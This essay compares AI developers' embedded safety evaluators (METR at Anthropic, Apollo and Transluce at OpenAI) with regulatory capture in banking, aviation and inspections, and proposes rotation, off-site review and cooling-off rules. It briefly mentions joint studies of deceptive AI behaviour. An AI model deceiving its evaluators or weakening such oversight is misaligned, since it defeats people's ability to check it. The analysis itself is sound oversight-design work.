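In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review what its supervisors had missed. Beim's team interviewed staff and described a culture in which examiners deferred to banks, looked for consensus before raising a problem and feared losing the banks' cooperation. One interviewee said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The interviewees were giving opinions in hindsight, after a crisis that many off-site regulators also missed, but they were criticising their own institution.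 Three weeks is also much shorter than any rotation period would be.

JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012 are a better-documented case. The bank's Chief Investment Office lost about $6.2 billion on complex bets on companies' debts, most of them placed from London. The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that JPMorgan had told them little about the trades and had left important data out of its regular reports. It also found that the Chief Investment Office had breached its own risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank had reported some of these breaches to the OCC, which did not follow up at the time.

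The Federal Reserve's inspector general found a different weakness. In 2010, Federal Reserve staff recommended a full examination of the Chief Investment Office, but the New York team never did it, partly because other work took priority. The team then lost some of its knowledge of the bank in a 2011 reorganisation. Rotation can cause the same loss, because a new examiner may not know what worried her predecessor. Regulators can reduce the problem by requiring written handovers and replacing one team member at a time.

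In 2013 foreign supervisors whom the OCC had invited to review its work advised it to reconsider keeping so many examiners at the banks. Examiners based elsewhere could compare several banks and would be less likely to adopt one bank's point of view. The OCC kept its on-site teams, but it expanded a group of specialists who compare banks and made rotation more formal. The Federal Reserve had created a national committee in 2010 to coordinate supervision of the largest firms.

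In 2004, after a case at Riggs Bank in Washington, Congress restricted when bank examiners can go to work for banks they have supervised. The OCC's lead examiner at Riggs had taken a job there in 2002, and Senate investigators found that he had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering. Taking the job made that advice hard to trust, whether or not he had the job in mind when he gave it. Under the 2004 law, senior examiners who supervised a bank for at least two of their last 12 months at the regulator may not work for that bank for a year after leaving.

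### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees act on its behalf, and they approved much of the 737 MAX. These employees were more like an AI developer's own safety staff than like an outside evaluator such as METR.

For the parts of the approval that the FAA chose to delegate, an authorised Boeing engineer reviewed the tests and calculations and confirmed that the design met the rules. The FAA had once appointed many such engineers and dealt with them directly, but under a system that began at Boeing in 2009, the company selected and managed them. Boeing had about 1,500 of these engineers, and an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw them.

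Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unexpected MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

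The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the representatives. Of those who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey covers the period when Boeing was seeking certification of the MAX, though it doesn't show that pressure changed any particular approval. Frightened employees may well have been less likely to answer, which would make these percentages too low.

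A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each new representative and assign its own experts to advise them. It also bars the company from interfering with representatives' work and protects their contact with the FAA. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation, partly because managers could still influence a representative's pay.

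The Boeing case supports giving outside evaluators free access to a developer's staff. The people who knew about the simulator test already worked inside Boeing, and the regulator needed to hear from them. OpenAI restricts such access by limiting which employees Apollo can talk to freely.

### What happens when the same inspector returns

Reviews of failures can't show how often familiarity causes harm. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) studied this more systematically by linking US Food and Drug Administration inspections of medical device factories to later product recalls. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a later recall was 21% higher after the investigator's second visit and 57% higher after the third.

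If 20 plants in 1,000 would have a recall after a first visit, for example, about 24 would after a second and 31 after a third. The researchers adjusted for differences between plants, but the agency did not assign investigators at random and may have sent the same person back to plants it already considered troublesome. The researchers also can't tell whether friendliness or boredom explains the result, since an investigator who saw nothing wrong last time may look less carefully.

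Ginger Zhe Jin and Jungmin Lee found a similar pattern in Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010. An inspector who was new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than one on a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute part of the gap to differences in strictness between inspectors and part to fresh eyes. Short, Toffel and Hugill likewise found that factory auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the audit team had visited the factory before.

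Research on financial audits suggests how rotation may work. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied China's rule that the partner in charge of an audit must change after a fixed period. Auditors required more corrections to clients' draft accounts in the new partner's first year, which fits the idea that a newcomer notices what a predecessor missed. They also required more in the departing partner's last year, which a new perspective can't explain. Most likely, the departing partner expected a successor to find anything left uncorrected.

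All these inspectors and auditors were visitors, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how quickly a permanent evaluator's judgment would change. An embedded evaluator gets much more social contact than someone who visits a factory every year or two, but she also learns much more. Even if she became 15% less likely to report a problem she saw, she might report more problems overall if she saw twice as many. The results therefore don't justify keeping evaluators out, but they do suggest that somebody new should regularly check the same work.

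### Which safeguards the AI agreements contain

Readers can compare the regulators' rules with what Anthropic, OpenAI and their evaluators have announced. A rule marked "None announced" may still exist in a private contract.

| Safeguard | Regulators' version | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term or rotation | Seven years at a nuclear plant; rotation of bank examiners | None announced | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
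| A second team off site | Specialist nuclear teams; staff who compare banks | None announced | None announced; the assessors have different assignments |
| Reporting line outside the company | Inspectors answer to their agency | The team answers to METR | Assessors answer to their own organisations; Transluce's full findings also go to a board committee |
| Limits on financial ties | No shares in listed nuclear companies | Evaluators should have no shares in Anthropic or funding from it | Conflict disclosures; OpenAI screens Transluce's staff |
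| Limits on later jobs | One-year ban for senior bank examiners | None announced | Cooling-off periods |

The biggest gap is the lack of a second team to check the embedded team's work. Confidentiality makes this gap harder to fill, because even METR's other researchers can't see what the six at Anthropic are working on. A few reviewers could sign the same confidentiality agreements, stay away from Anthropic's offices and re-examine a sample of the evidence every few months. They would need the raw records, because a summary by the embedded team would leave out anything that team had missed.

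OpenAI's fixed terms leave less time for friendships to form, but they don't prevent a long relationship between organisations. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on several joint studies of deceptive behaviour before the pilot, and Transluce intends to return for a broader assessment in early 2027. A group that keeps returning has a reason to protect the relationship, even if each visit is short. Having a different group repeat part of the work would help more than giving the same group a few weeks away between visits.

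The protocols OpenAI announced include cooling-off periods. The value of these periods depends on how long they last and whether they cover assessors who later join OpenAI. California's 12-month rule for auditors doesn't address that move.

The rule against financial ties seems looser for Anthropic's other evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators should not own shares in the developer or receive funding from it. But Anthropic pays Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they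 assess. Accenture would have to give up either its evaluator role or the joint business group to meet that standard.

### A gap in the evaluators' own rules

Evaluators also have their own standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to describe its working conditions at OpenAI. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, a sharp critic of the standard, points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that its employment question covers only whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. It doesn't cover recent jobs or job offers. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

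According to Bak-Coleman, METR disclosed that one evaluator on its autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, and disclosing the talks was better than hiding them, but a federal inspector in the same position would have had to stop working on the inspection. Bak-Coleman gives no evidence that the talks affected the findings, though readers have no good way to rule it out.

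He also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assignment on that ground. Goodfire could be too harsh on OpenAI, or could learn something useful to Anthropic. Limits on financial ties should therefore cover competitors as well as the company under assessment.

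### Why AI evaluators are in a weaker position

The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, and a bank regulator can fine a bank or restrict its business, but METR has no such powers. A nuclear inspector who upsets a plant manager keeps her office and salary, whereas a developer can decline to renew an evaluator's agreement. Results from regulators may therefore understate how much pressure AI evaluators will feel.

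A nuclear inspector can work at many plants or engineering firms, but an AI evaluator's rare skills are worth most to the handful of companies she assesses. The prospect of a job at Anthropic, for example, may influence her even if she never applies. A one-year ban on joining companies she has assessed would help, but a small evaluation group might lose recruits who want to keep that option. Evaluators' funders could pay departing staff during that year. If two people left a six-person team every year and each received $400,000, this would cost $800,000 a year, which is affordable for METR but probably not for a new nonprofit.

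Regulators' rotation periods are also too long for evaluators at AI developers. A developer may release several generations of models in a year, so an evaluator who stayed for seven years would outlast most of the systems and many of the colleagues she started with. Stays of one or two years, with staggered replacements, seem more sensible because they would give evaluators time to learn the company's systems without making anyone indispensable.

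AI evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential by law. The evaluators can publish their findings, so other researchers can notice if they have become too lenient. This protection depends on what evidence the developer allows them to publish.

### What the first assessments could show

METR's work on Anthropic already provides a baseline. In May, before the embedding agreement, METR (2026) concluded that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its criticisms included a staff survey's small sample and imprecise questions. METR reviewed the next report in November (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early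 warning.

Publishing that disagreement is a sign of independence, especially as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's companion assessment found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That finding is harder to interpret, because a result that alarms safety researchers might please investors. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. It is therefore evidence of how METR behaved with deep access, but it doesn't show how the embedded team will behave after a year inside the company.

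The public can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could state its main conclusions freely. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported no important redactions except where noted. The increase in redactions may only reflect the subject, since a method for speeding up research is an obvious trade secret. An increase across reports on the same subject would be more worrying.

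Later reviews could become milder because METR had grown close to Anthropic or because Anthropic had fixed its problems. An off-site team could help distinguish the two by rating how serious the same findings are, using the same evidence but without seeing the embedded team's ratings. Suppose the two teams rated 30 findings and disagreed on all of them, with the embedded team milder on 21. If neither team tended to be milder, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. If the gap was small in the first three months and grew steadily, familiarity would be a likely cause. The off-site team could still be wrong about a particular finding because it would know less about how Anthropic works.

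Evaluators' requests for access are another useful record. If an assessor made 40 requests in its first month and OpenAI refused ten, but by the fourth month the assessor made only five and OpenAI refused none, the assessor might have had everything it needed, or it might have stopped asking for things OpenAI might refuse. Transluce's promised list of requests and refusals would be more useful if it also included the date of each request and the questions Transluce decided not to pursue.

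Evaluation groups could also publish how many of their embedded staff later join the developer, how soon they join, and when the job talks began. If three of METR's six joined Anthropic within a year of leaving the team, METR should have people with no prospect of a job there re-examine the findings those three had worked on, although the moves would not prove that they had been lenient.
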